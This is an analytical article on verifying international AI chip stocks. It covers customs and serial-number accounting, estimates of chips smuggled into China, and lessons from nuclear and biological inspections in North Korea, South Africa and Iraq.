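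Every lawful shipment between countries leaves two records, one at each end, and an authority can match them. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks them to explain any mismatches. Customs data is also becoming useful to outsiders. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a tool that uses it to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. But customs codes often group AI servers with other computers, so analysts must infer what each shipment contained.

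Smuggled chips appear in neither the destination's customs records nor its declaration, so comparing the two shows no gap. The gap appears in the country the chips were smuggled out of, which recorded their import but not their export. An authority that suspects smuggling into one country therefore needs balances for the countries the chips may have passed through.

Chips that break without a certificate look the same in the account as hidden chips. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, the rough upper figure from Meta's training run, a country with 1 million chips would lose 90,000 a year, and the gap would grow by that much annually if owners threw them away without reporting it. Nuclear accountants have a similar problem with waste that nobody can yet recover. They move it to a separate account, where it stays under safeguards.

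The number of chips in transit depends on how many are imported each week and how long delivery takes. The invented country imports about 7,700 H100e a week, so if delivery takes four weeks, about 31,000 are in transit at any time. The number will be higher just after a large shipment leaves the factory.

Even if every owner reports honestly, the register contains typing mistakes and chips declared by two owners. It also omits holdings below the reporting threshold. The example assumes there are no such holdings, but in practice the authority should estimate them from sellers' records of small sales and give them their own line.

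### Nuclear material and countable items

Nuclear inspectors have used nearly the same formula for decades. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the physical stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, which is what the records imply should be there. A positive result means that the inspectors found less than that. MUF can also be negative when a plant appears to have gained material.

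A non-zero result means different things in different plants. The IAEA expects one where operators handle bulk materials such as uranium powder and plutonium solution, because they weigh and sample these with some error. Its standard figure for that error is 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, 4 per cent at a scrap store and 25 per cent at a waste store.

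At a plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an expected error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting alone can't show whether somebody has taken a few kilograms from such a plant, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

When nuclear material comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Inspectors have to investigate any other result, though the cause may only be a clerical mistake. Baker notes that the IAEA tracks fuel assemblies by serial number. Chips could be tracked the same way if makers, sellers and owners all recorded the serial numbers from factory to site.

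Without those numbers, a chip account is like a poor bulk account. Even Epoch AI's sales estimates are often significantly uncertain because most chip companies don't publish exact figures, and better arithmetic can't correct errors in the underlying data.

Chip inspectors could borrow another check from nuclear accounting. The IAEA compares a plant's accounts with its operating records. For instance, inspectors can use a reactor's power output to calculate how much plutonium it should have made. Chip inspectors could compare a factory's accounts with its machine logs and its consumption of wafers and memory. A state that wanted to hide production would have to falsify all of these consistently.

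### The world account at the end of 2025

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. No world register exists, but Epoch AI's figures allow a comparison of chips sold with chips running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

| Possible cause of a difference | Million H100e |
|---|---|
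| Installation takes two quarters | 8 |
| Installation takes one quarter | 4 |
| Sales estimate is wrong by 5% | 1 |
| Hidden stock of 1.5% | 0.3 |

The lag alone produces a gap 13 times the size of the hidden stock in Plan A's pessimistic case. The lag also varies between companies and over time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it took weeks. The date of sale is uncertain too, because Nvidia may book revenue when it sells to a server manufacturer, before the final buyer has received the chips.

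A small error in the estimated lag can hide a large stock. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100e, or roughly 300,000 a week, so an error of one week in the average installation time would create or conceal a gap as large as the entire hidden stock. The flow was much larger by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips that quarter.

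A register can remove most of this problem by covering chips in warehouses as well as in working data centres, as both published designs do. Chips awaiting installation are then declared too, so the lag no longer creates a gap. But the error in the sales estimate remains. For a hidden stock of 300,000 H100e to be at least twice the error in the account, that error could be no larger than 150,000 H100e, or 0.75 per cent of the world stock. Uranium enrichment plants meet that standard, but their operators can weigh the material, while outside analysts have to estimate chip sales.

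The sales estimate may also leave out some makers. Epoch AI's sales data covers chips from Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google. ChinaTalk counts about 160,000 H100e from other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba and Baidu. That is more than half the size of the hidden stock, and those companies sold the chips openly.

Waiting won't help either. If the world stock grows to 200 million H100e, a 5 per cent error is 10 million, while the chips hidden in 2025 still number only 300,000.

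### What a serial-number audit could find

An audit by serial number doesn't require an estimate of the total. If makers report the serial number of every chip they have sold, and every declaration lists serial numbers too, the authority can compare the two lists. It crosses out the numbers that appear on both, then those of chips that are in transit or have a certificate of destruction. The remaining numbers belong to chips that nobody has accounted for.

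For simplicity, this estimate treats each H100e as one chip and assumes that clerks have mistyped one chip number in a thousand. Among 20 million chips, that would produce 20,000 false mismatches, and a hidden stock of 300,000 would add 15 times as many. The two kinds also look different, because typing mistakes should be scattered across all owners, while a large hidden stock probably came through a limited number of buyers. Investigators can also trace each unmatched number to a model, a date and a first buyer they can question.

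The same matching exposes chips that appear twice. In a plain total, a chip declared by two owners cancels out one that is missing.

A dishonest owner could still declare the right numbers for chips that are somewhere else. Random checks like those in Baker's design could expose this. If 1.5 per cent of entries are false and inspectors can visit any site on the register, 153 checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding a false entry, whether the register holds 1 million chips or 20 million.

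Neither check can detect a chip that its maker left off the sales list, so a serial-number audit is most convincing when the maker and the suspected holder are in different countries and have no reason to protect each other. Nvidia's list would be good evidence about chips in China, but a Chinese maker's list would be weaker evidence about its own government's stock.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

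The gap is hardest to calculate for China because much of its supply was smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It combined an estimate of the chips leaving lawful supply chains with an estimate of those on sale inside China.

The first begins with allegations in court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, went missing or left for China. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other case is Megaspeed, and its estimate is itself a compute balance. It starts with the at least 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported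 and subtracts the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI then discounts these allegations because many are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. For example, it counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. Finally, it scales up the total to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling has been detected.

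A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on the last step, adjusting for smuggling that investigators haven't noticed. Using the middle of each range leaves about 190,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's general discount of 20 per cent for inaccurate reports reduces that to about 153,000. If investigators have noticed 25 per cent of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000, not far from the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's simulation. If they have noticed 10 per cent, the total is 1.5 million, and if they have noticed 80 per cent, it is 190,000. Those two totals are close to the ends of the simulation's range, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

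Nobody has measured the detection rate. For its estimate, Epoch AI draws on studies in which about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud came to light. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable but doesn't narrow the range much. The report gives the upper end of the range as 80 per cent in its main text and 60 per cent in a note.

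The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had also banned the H20. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

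The two estimates overlap, but they share several cases, and reporters who find a smuggling ring often learn about both ends of it. The seller method also comes from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Agreement between these figures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

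### ChinaTalk's two counts

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, looked more broadly at how much computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. Aqib Zakaria counted supply and Nick Corvino estimated demand.

ChinaTalk's supply count has four parts. Lawful imports, mostly from Nvidia, account for about 460,000 H100e, and smuggled chips account for 452,000. Chinese companies made another 904,000. The largest part, 1.03 million, is chips that Chinese companies rent or use in overseas data centres. The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, although the companion article rounds it to 2.7 million. Without the chips abroad, the total is about 1.8 million.

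Estimates of smuggling depend on which cases have become public. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case. The chips abroad are even harder to count, and all four large American cloud companies declined to tell him how much of their computing serves Chinese customers.

The demand count starts from the work the chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so Corvino assumes 55 per cent utilisation, which raises the number needed to 431,000. He estimates that training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. On his assumptions, a chip in a training cluster works about 2,336 hours a year, so training needs another 128,000 H100e. The two unrounded figures add up to about 558,000.

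The work needs a minimum of about 560,000 chips. Corvino reaches the published total of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment. At 30 per cent the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 per cent it would be 5.6 million. Near 20 per cent, each percentage point changes the total by about 140,000. He says the 20 per cent comes from conversations and the range that others commonly propose.

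This last step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because an earlier step divided by 55 per cent. Only about 271,000 chips are at work at an average moment, across both services and training. If those are 20 per cent of the stock, the total is about 1.4 million. The 20 per cent could instead mean the share of chips in service, but then four out of five Chinese chips would be out of service, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply one to two out of five worldwide.

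The two authors worked separately and compared numbers only after both had finished, so neither adjusted his result to match. The counts also use mostly different data. But the demand method could have produced almost anything between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so landing within 100,000 of the supply count was largely luck. Corvino warns that both counts may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. ChinaTalk's later article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the combined result more loosely as 2.5 to 2.8 million. The supply count is the better guide because a reader can check and replace each part of it.

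### A trial balance for China

A balance for China should leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those belong in other countries' accounts. It also needs a declared stock, but China has not filed one, so the nearest substitute is the National Data Administration's official total of about 1.59 million H100e at the end of 2025. All figures in the table are in millions of H100e.

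| Entry | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Chinese production | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Total inside China | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Official total | −1.59 | −1.59 |
| Gap | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The two totals are very close, but again they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its figures for lawful Nvidia imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI, and both estimates of smuggling build on the CNAS study. Much of the 250,000 H100e gap between their lawful totals probably comes from the chips of smaller Chinese designers, which only ChinaTalk counts.

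An official can infer almost nothing from the gap alone. China's official total exceeds its known supply by 180,000 H100e if smuggling was at the low end of Epoch AI's range, and falls short of it by 1.13 million if smuggling was at the high end. Neither column excludes broken chips, and a failure rate of 9 per cent for a single year would remove about 160,000, most of the gap in the first column. The official figure may also leave out chips that companies have bought but not installed.

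The first row is more informative because, on either estimate, China reports more computing power than it could have bought lawfully or made. The most likely reason is that its total includes smuggled chips. Selling them is not illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese data centre has little reason to leave them out of a domestic return. Differences in how the two sides convert older chips could also explain some of the excess.

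### Unfinished chips and Chinese production

Chips made in China's own factories are also hard to count because they can exist as separate parts. The processor begins as a bare piece of silicon called a die. The chip can do AI work only after packaging joins one or more dies to stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A state can store dies for years and package them when memory becomes available.

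Memory seems to limit China's AI chip production more than dies do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Die production is easier to increase. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculates that if yields were slightly better than its cautious forecast, SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, could make several million dies while using less of its capacity.

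Some dies also came from abroad. In 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that Huawei had obtained them through shell companies despite US rules. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. ChinaTalk's count of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs would have required about 1.9 million dies, so Huawei could have built nearly all of these chips from the foreign stock. Much of SMIC's output might then still be in storage, but outsiders can't tell without SMIC's production records.

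How stored dies appear depends on where the authority counts production. If it counts dies as they leave the wafer factory, a large store of them looks like a large stock of missing chips. If it counts only finished chips, it misses the stored dies, and packaging them could add hundreds of thousands of H100e in a few months. Two million dies could make at most a million 910Cs, equal to about 770,000 H100e.

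Separate accounts for dies, memory and finished chips would avoid both mistakes. Each chip model needs a fixed number of dies and memory stacks, so whichever is in shorter supply limits how many chips a factory can have finished. An inspector who knew that a factory had received memory for 200,000 chips could reject a claim that it had packaged 300,000. Smuggling memory or switching to slower types weakens this check.

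### Chips sold before the records begin

Any new regime starts with a stock of chips that nobody tracked. Appendix D of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how governments might find them. Owners would have to report their clusters, and the authority would check those reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, server manufacturers and distributors.

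A few years of records would cover most of the computing power, because the stock has grown so fast. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 3 per cent of it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter had grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock itself grew at that rate, the older chips would make up about 6 per cent. But a hidden 1.5 per cent of the stock could consist entirely of these older chips, which the records would miss.

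Resale is a bigger problem than age. Suppose 95 per cent of sales at each step leave a record that investigators can follow. After three steps they can trace 86 per cent of the chips, leaving about 140,000 of every million with no known owner. The authority knows these chips exist because the maker listed them, but it has to find them some other way.

MIRI's draft therefore adds methods that don't start with the seller. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, which would document losses that otherwise go unexplained. Chipmakers could bundle location tracking with security updates, but owners can refuse the updates and a capable state could probably defeat the tracking. Police could pose as buyers or sellers and watch the repair trade, where chips without paperwork are likely to turn up.

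The draft rates how useful each method is for clusters of different sizes. For a government searching its own territory, it rates sales records very useful for clusters of 1,000 H100e or more but only somewhat useful for those of 100 or fewer. For foreign inspectors, it rates the same records very useful even for clusters as small as 16 H100e. The rating for foreign inspectors seems optimistic, since the draft also suggests that they might see only samples of the sales data.

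Appendix D has a faster timetable than the staged plan in the draft's commentary on Article V. Authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take two years. The draft predicts that authorities would register most chips early, because a few large sites hold most of them. This prediction relies on data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers only 10 to 20 per cent of existing systems and probably over-represents large and well-publicised ones. If small clusters hold more of the world's chips than that data suggests, the opening stock will stay uncertain for longer.

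MIRI argues that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. That is likely for foreign chips, because the buyer does not control the maker's records. It is much less certain when a state makes its own chips, because the same government can instruct both the factory and the secret project. For those chips, the best evidence of past production may be foreign suppliers' records of the machines, materials and memory they sold to the factories.

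## Judging whether a gap shows hidden chips

The invented country's balance ended with an unexplained gap of 40,000 H100e. Those chips could be in a secret data centre, or in a warehouse that somebody forgot to list. To judge which is more likely, an authority has to compare how often a gap like this appears when a country is hiding chips with how often it appears when a country is honest.

### What makes a gap suspicious

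The size of a gap means little until the authority compares it with the account's likely error. In the example, that error was about 34,000 H100e, so an honest country would show a gap of 40,000 or more by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Better records of the opening stock cut the error to about 18,000, and a gap that large would then appear by chance only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Both percentages assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

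A gap that lasts is more worrying than one that closes, because it rules out delays. Late shipments arrive within weeks, so a gap they cause should disappear from the next balance. A lasting gap could come from a hidden stock, but it could also come from a mistake in the opening stock, because each later account builds on that figure.

How the shortfall is spread among owners also matters. Careless bookkeeping is the likely cause if 250 owners are each missing 160 chips, whereas if one buyer is missing 36,000, investigators have a specific party to question. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs are a concentrated gap, although some may have been in rooms that Nvidia's staff never entered.

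A gap is stronger evidence of hidden chips when independent evidence also points to them, such as a large electricity supply to a building that appears in no register. Two estimates that use the same sales figures are not independent.

Most gaps will have innocent causes, and each cause has a document that could clear it.

| Innocent cause | How the gap behaves | What would clear it |
|---|---|---|
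| Chips in transit | Closes when the shipment arrives | Carrier's record and signed receipt |
| Chips in boxes awaiting installation | Closes as the site opens | Warehouse list with serial numbers |
| Broken chips thrown away | Grows steadily across many owners | Repair records, scrap dealer's receipts |
| Exports that nobody recorded | Matches a surplus in another country | Customs entry in the receiving country |
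| Cancelled or returned orders | Appears only in the maker's sales figures | Credit notes and delivery logs |
| Lawful holdings below the threshold | Consists of many small lots | Sellers' records of small sales |
| Different counting dates | Appears around the filing date | Both filings, with their dates |
| Wrong conversion to H100e | Vanishes when the account counts chips | Serial numbers listed by model |
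| Dies that nobody has packaged yet | Lies with the chip factory | Packaging logs and memory deliveries |

A holder can forge a certificate of destruction, so the most reliable documents come from a party with no reason to help the holder, such as a foreign customs office.

### From a gap to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let h be the chance, before anyone looks at the balance, that a country is hiding chips. Let a be the share of hiding countries that show a gap like this one, and b the share of honest countries that do. After such a gap appears, the chance that the country is hiding chips is

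ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 10 per cent, a is 80 per cent and b is 30 per cent. Among 1,000 such countries, 100 are hiding chips, and 80 of them show the gap. Of the 900 honest countries, 270 show it too. The authority therefore sees 350 gaps, of which 80, or 23 per cent, come from countries hiding chips, so anyone who accuses a country on this evidence will be wrong about three times in four.

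Now suppose better records cut the share of honest countries that show the gap to 3 per cent. Only 27 honest countries then show it, so cheats account for 80 of the 107 gaps, or 75 per cent. The cheats behave as before, but the gap has become good evidence because fewer honest countries show it.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. The next table varies that figure and keeps the other assumptions. "Poor records" means an honest rate of 30 per cent, and "good records" means 3 per cent.

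| Chance of hiding beforehand | After a gap, poor records | After a gap, good records | After no gap, good records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| 50% | 73% | 96% | 17% |

When records are poor, an official who trusts the country can put the chance of hidden chips at 3 per cent, while one who distrusts it puts the chance at 73 per cent from the same gap. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they started from different estimates. Good records only partly narrow the disagreement, so an authority should publish its starting estimate and the reasons for it.

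Separate evidence enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose satellite pictures show a large cooling plant at an unlisted site, and that such plants turn up in 40 per cent of hiding cases and 4 per cent of honest ones. This evidence alone raises the probability of hidden chips from 23 per cent to 75 per cent, as much as the better records did. The better records and the cooling plant together raise it to 97 per cent.

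Real inspectors have never had such tidy numbers. Three older cases show where their evidence came from and how far they could trust it.

### North Korea: samples that contradicted the account

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The next month the country declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves radioactive waste, whose composition should match that of the plutonium. Inspectors took samples of both.

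The plutonium and waste samples did not match each other, and neither fitted the history North Korea had given for the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't make a pair, which meant that another two gloves had to exist somewhere. The analysis also pointed to several operations instead of one, but it could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

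Blix told the council that mistakes in such declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. In North Korea it cleared up some minor ones, but the major ones, which had begun to emerge in July 1992, remained unresolved after months of questions, further samples and meetings between experts.

Other evidence then supported the same conclusion. In September 1992 two officials visited a building that their hosts said had one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping. Pictures from that autumn showed a second site, laid out like a waste store, being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

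Chips are also harder to hide when they are running. The servers for 40,000 H100s would fit in an ordinary warehouse, but running them takes about 40 megawatts, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat.

North Korea refused access to both sites, arguing that they were military and that the agency had relied on information from another country. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, its first for an undeclared site. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance.

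That finding rested on North Korea's refusal to co-operate. The board added that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, which is a weaker claim than that some had. A chip treaty could likewise let the authority act on a refusal without first proving that a hidden stock exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal as a procedural breach, and that other states could also presume it hides a real violation. That presumption needs more caution than the procedural breach, because an honest government may also refuse to open a military building.

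This case is much stronger evidence than an ordinary gap. The inspectors tested the material itself rather than relying on anyone's bookkeeping, and it is hard to see how an honest country could have produced those samples.

### South Africa: a discrepancy that old records explained

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of enriched uranium. An IAEA team had to establish whether the declaration was complete. For each of the country's two enrichment plants, the team compared how much uranium-235 (the form that reactors and bombs need) went in with how much came out, and the amounts did not match at either plant.

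The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) offers a mundane explanation for the gap. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a valuable product and a larger quantity of depleted uranium. The operators had measured the product properly, but they had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium because it was worth so little. A later outside calculation put the resulting uncertainty at 256 kilograms of uranium-235 at two standard deviations, about ten times what the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb, so the uranium balance alone could not exclude a hidden stock.

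So the team looked for records that would have been hard to falsify consistently. It compared production logs with transfers between plants, equipment running times and, from 1980 onwards, the pilot plant's electricity use. The records agreed with one another and with the declared output. Safeguards rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

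*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, collects inspectors' recollections of the work. One inspector remembers reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Foreign agencies, including the FBI, dated samples of the documents to check that they were not recent forgeries.

Outsiders were still suspicious in February 1993, when the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* quoted a US government report that mentioned "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance. Experts were asking whether uranium lost inside the process could explain the discrepancy.

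The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that, after four more visits, the team had substantially reduced the discrepancy at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant by going back over particular periods of operation and shutdown. South Africa had also supplied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to that plant. The agency concluded that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it. It left the discrepancy at the other plant for later because that plant made only low-enriched uranium. A chip authority could likewise pursue 5,000 missing chips of the newest model before 5,000 old ones.

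But on 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had secretly built nuclear weapons and since dismantled them. The uranium from the bombs was all in the declared stock, so no balance could have exposed the programme. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in the PNNL interviews that the clue was the amount of highly enriched uranium, which was far more than the country's research reactor needed. A chip register that lists ownership but not use could also balance while a programme stayed hidden.

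The case also suggests that a helpful host may not be a fully honest one. In 1992 the IAEA praised South Africa's co-operation, and its team visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where the hosts showed it a building described as a store and workshop. The team reported no evidence of nuclear testing. That was accurate but incomplete, because the site had two shafts dug in the 1970s for an underground test. South Africa's co-operation made its uranium account easier to check, but it was poor evidence about matters the inspectors had not yet thought to ask about.

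### Iraq: a gap that was right in 1995 and wrong in 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq maintained that its military biological programme had produced only ten basic research papers. The Middle East Policy Council dates the first breakthrough to late 1994, when UNSCOM found that an Iraqi state purchasing office had imported large quantities of growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria.

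Iraq replied that the media were for hospital laboratories but could not account for a significant part of them, according to UNSCOM findings collected by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that 17 tonnes were missing. UNSCOM found that Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tonnes would have lasted them at least 85 years.

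This gap had every suspicious feature: it was far larger than any plausible error, it persisted, and one office had placed the orders. Other governments also supplied documents that supported UNSCOM's conclusion, and Iraq could not alter them. According to a United Nations report, Iraq offered in the spring of 1995 to settle the biological questions if UNSCOM first closed every other file. On 1 July it admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. It admitted more in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

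Iraq kept poor records when it destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, and the questions this left were still open when inspectors returned in November 2002, according to a UN history, *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials*. Inspectors could not account for about 2,160 kilograms of growth media, among other items. Washington had taken such gaps as evidence of a stockpile, but American-led teams searched for one after the invasion and found none.

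Growth media were missing in both 1995 and 2003, but the gap was much stronger evidence of a weapons programme in 1995. An Iraq with no such programme would almost certainly not have bought and lost 17 tonnes. By 2003, an Iraq that had burned and buried its weapons without records would show a gap whether or not it had kept any. If such a gap appears in 95 per cent of hiding cases and 90 per cent of honest ones, an official who thought it 50 per cent likely that Iraq was hiding weapons should have raised that estimate only to 51 per cent. Suspicion in 2003 had to rest on other evidence, mostly Iraq's earlier lies.

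Those lies were a fair reason to start with a high estimate of the chance that weapons existed, but not to count the gap again as new evidence. Blix, who by then led the inspectors, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against concluding that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he also said he could not rule out that they did.

A government that destroys chips on its own, even in good faith, may later struggle to prove that they are gone, as Iraq did after it destroyed weapons without inspectors present in 1991. MIRI's draft forbids anyone to destroy chips without oversight, which protects the owner as much as the inspector.

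### Following up a gap

The authority first tells the holder which entries fail to match and asks for the documents in the table above, because this takes little effort and accuses nobody. South Africa's experience suggests keeping purchase, repair and electricity records for as long as the chips exist, since most of that country's account could not have been checked if records had been kept for only five years.

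The inquiry also needs deadlines. About seven months passed between the first inconsistencies in North Korea and the formal demand for a special inspection, which gave the country time to plant trees. A chip inquiry can't wait that long, because at the speed MIRI assumes, 40,000 H100s could in principle repeat the training of gpt-oss-120B in about a day and a half, and a haulage firm could move the servers within days. A reasonable deadline for serial numbers would be one week, with access soon afterwards.

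If the documents do not settle the matter, inspectors have to see the chips or the building where they suspect the chips are. Under managed access, the host may shield its secrets as long as the inspectors' question is answered. The IAEA told North Korea that it only wanted to know what the spaces under the floor were for and had no interest in the military equipment above them. It also insisted that labeling a site military could not exempt it from inspection. South Africa later limited access to records that would have revealed how its bombs worked, letting only Perricos and one colleague study them. Perricos chose a colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking area and so could follow Afrikaans, and the two spent about four days in a vault comparing papers.

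An inspector usually needs to check whether chips with particular serial numbers are in the room. The host can switch off the machines, cover its screens and still let the inspector scan the labels. If the host says a building contains no AI chips, inspectors could choose several rooms at random and measure the power supply and cooling.

Satellite images and electricity records help to decide which buildings to visit, but they can't detect chips stored in boxes, which use no power and give off no heat. If a satellite search finds nothing, a secret working data centre is less likely, but the holder could still be storing chips secretly.

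Staff can provide information that technical devices cannot. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. All three could start with little preparation, whereas most of the technical devices Baker and colleagues propose still need development. But nobody knows how well these layers would work against a state, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Interviewers can at least question people separately about plain facts, such as how many racks they maintained, and compare the answers.

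A host government can undermine interviews, as Iraq did. In March 2003, UN News (2003) reported Blix's complaint that no one outside Iraq's list of nominees would agree to be interviewed without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness. A treaty should guarantee interviews without minders, possibly abroad, with the witness's family allowed to come along. This would also help honest governments. Iraq gave inspectors the names of people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction of weapons, and credible testimony from them might have made up for some of the missing records.

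### How long could a hidden data centre last?

The figures in the debate over Plan A are judgements rather than measurements. If the critic's 70 per cent chance of exposure by espionage over ten years reflects a constant yearly risk, about half of covert projects would last at least six years.

Hidden nuclear and biological sites give a rough comparison. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, about two years after construction began, and its plant at Fordow became public in 2009, about three years after construction began. Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001, and Israel bombed it in 2007. Iraq's main anthrax factory, Al Hakam, dated from 1988, and Iraq admitted its purpose only in 1995, although inspectors had been able to visit it since 1991.

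These sites stayed hidden for between two and seven years. The list leaves out any that nobody has found, which makes hiding look harder than it is. On the other hand, intelligence services sometimes knew about a site well before the public did. A chip authority should worry most that a hidden site could finish a large training run in less time than even the quickest of these discoveries took. xAI had the first 100,000 chips of its Memphis data centre running about four months after work began.

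### Doubt that inspection cannot remove

A search that finds nothing cannot prove that a country has no hidden chips, but it can make a large stock very unlikely. Suppose the starting chance is again 10 per cent and a search would find a stock of 50,000 chips nine times in ten. If it finds nothing, the chance of such a stock falls to about 1 per cent. If the same search would find 1,000 chips only one time in ten, the chance of a stock that size falls only from 10 to about 9 per cent. A treaty therefore has to define how many hidden chips matter, as nuclear safeguards already do for nuclear material. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) explains that the purpose of those safeguards is the timely detection of "significant quantities" of diverted material.

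Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, argues that choosing such a number is a political act. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismic data. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

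Daley worries mainly about a feedback loop. In his scenario, the United States and China must declare every AI training run above a certain size. An inspector who checks these declarations also learns how quickly the other side can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. Even a series of bare totals can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments once an analyst combines it with satellite pictures and data on hiring and power use, and better software may extract more from the same data years later. The host country fears this, so it shares less. The inspectors are then less sure, and opponents of the treaty in the inspectors' own country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the host more afraid.

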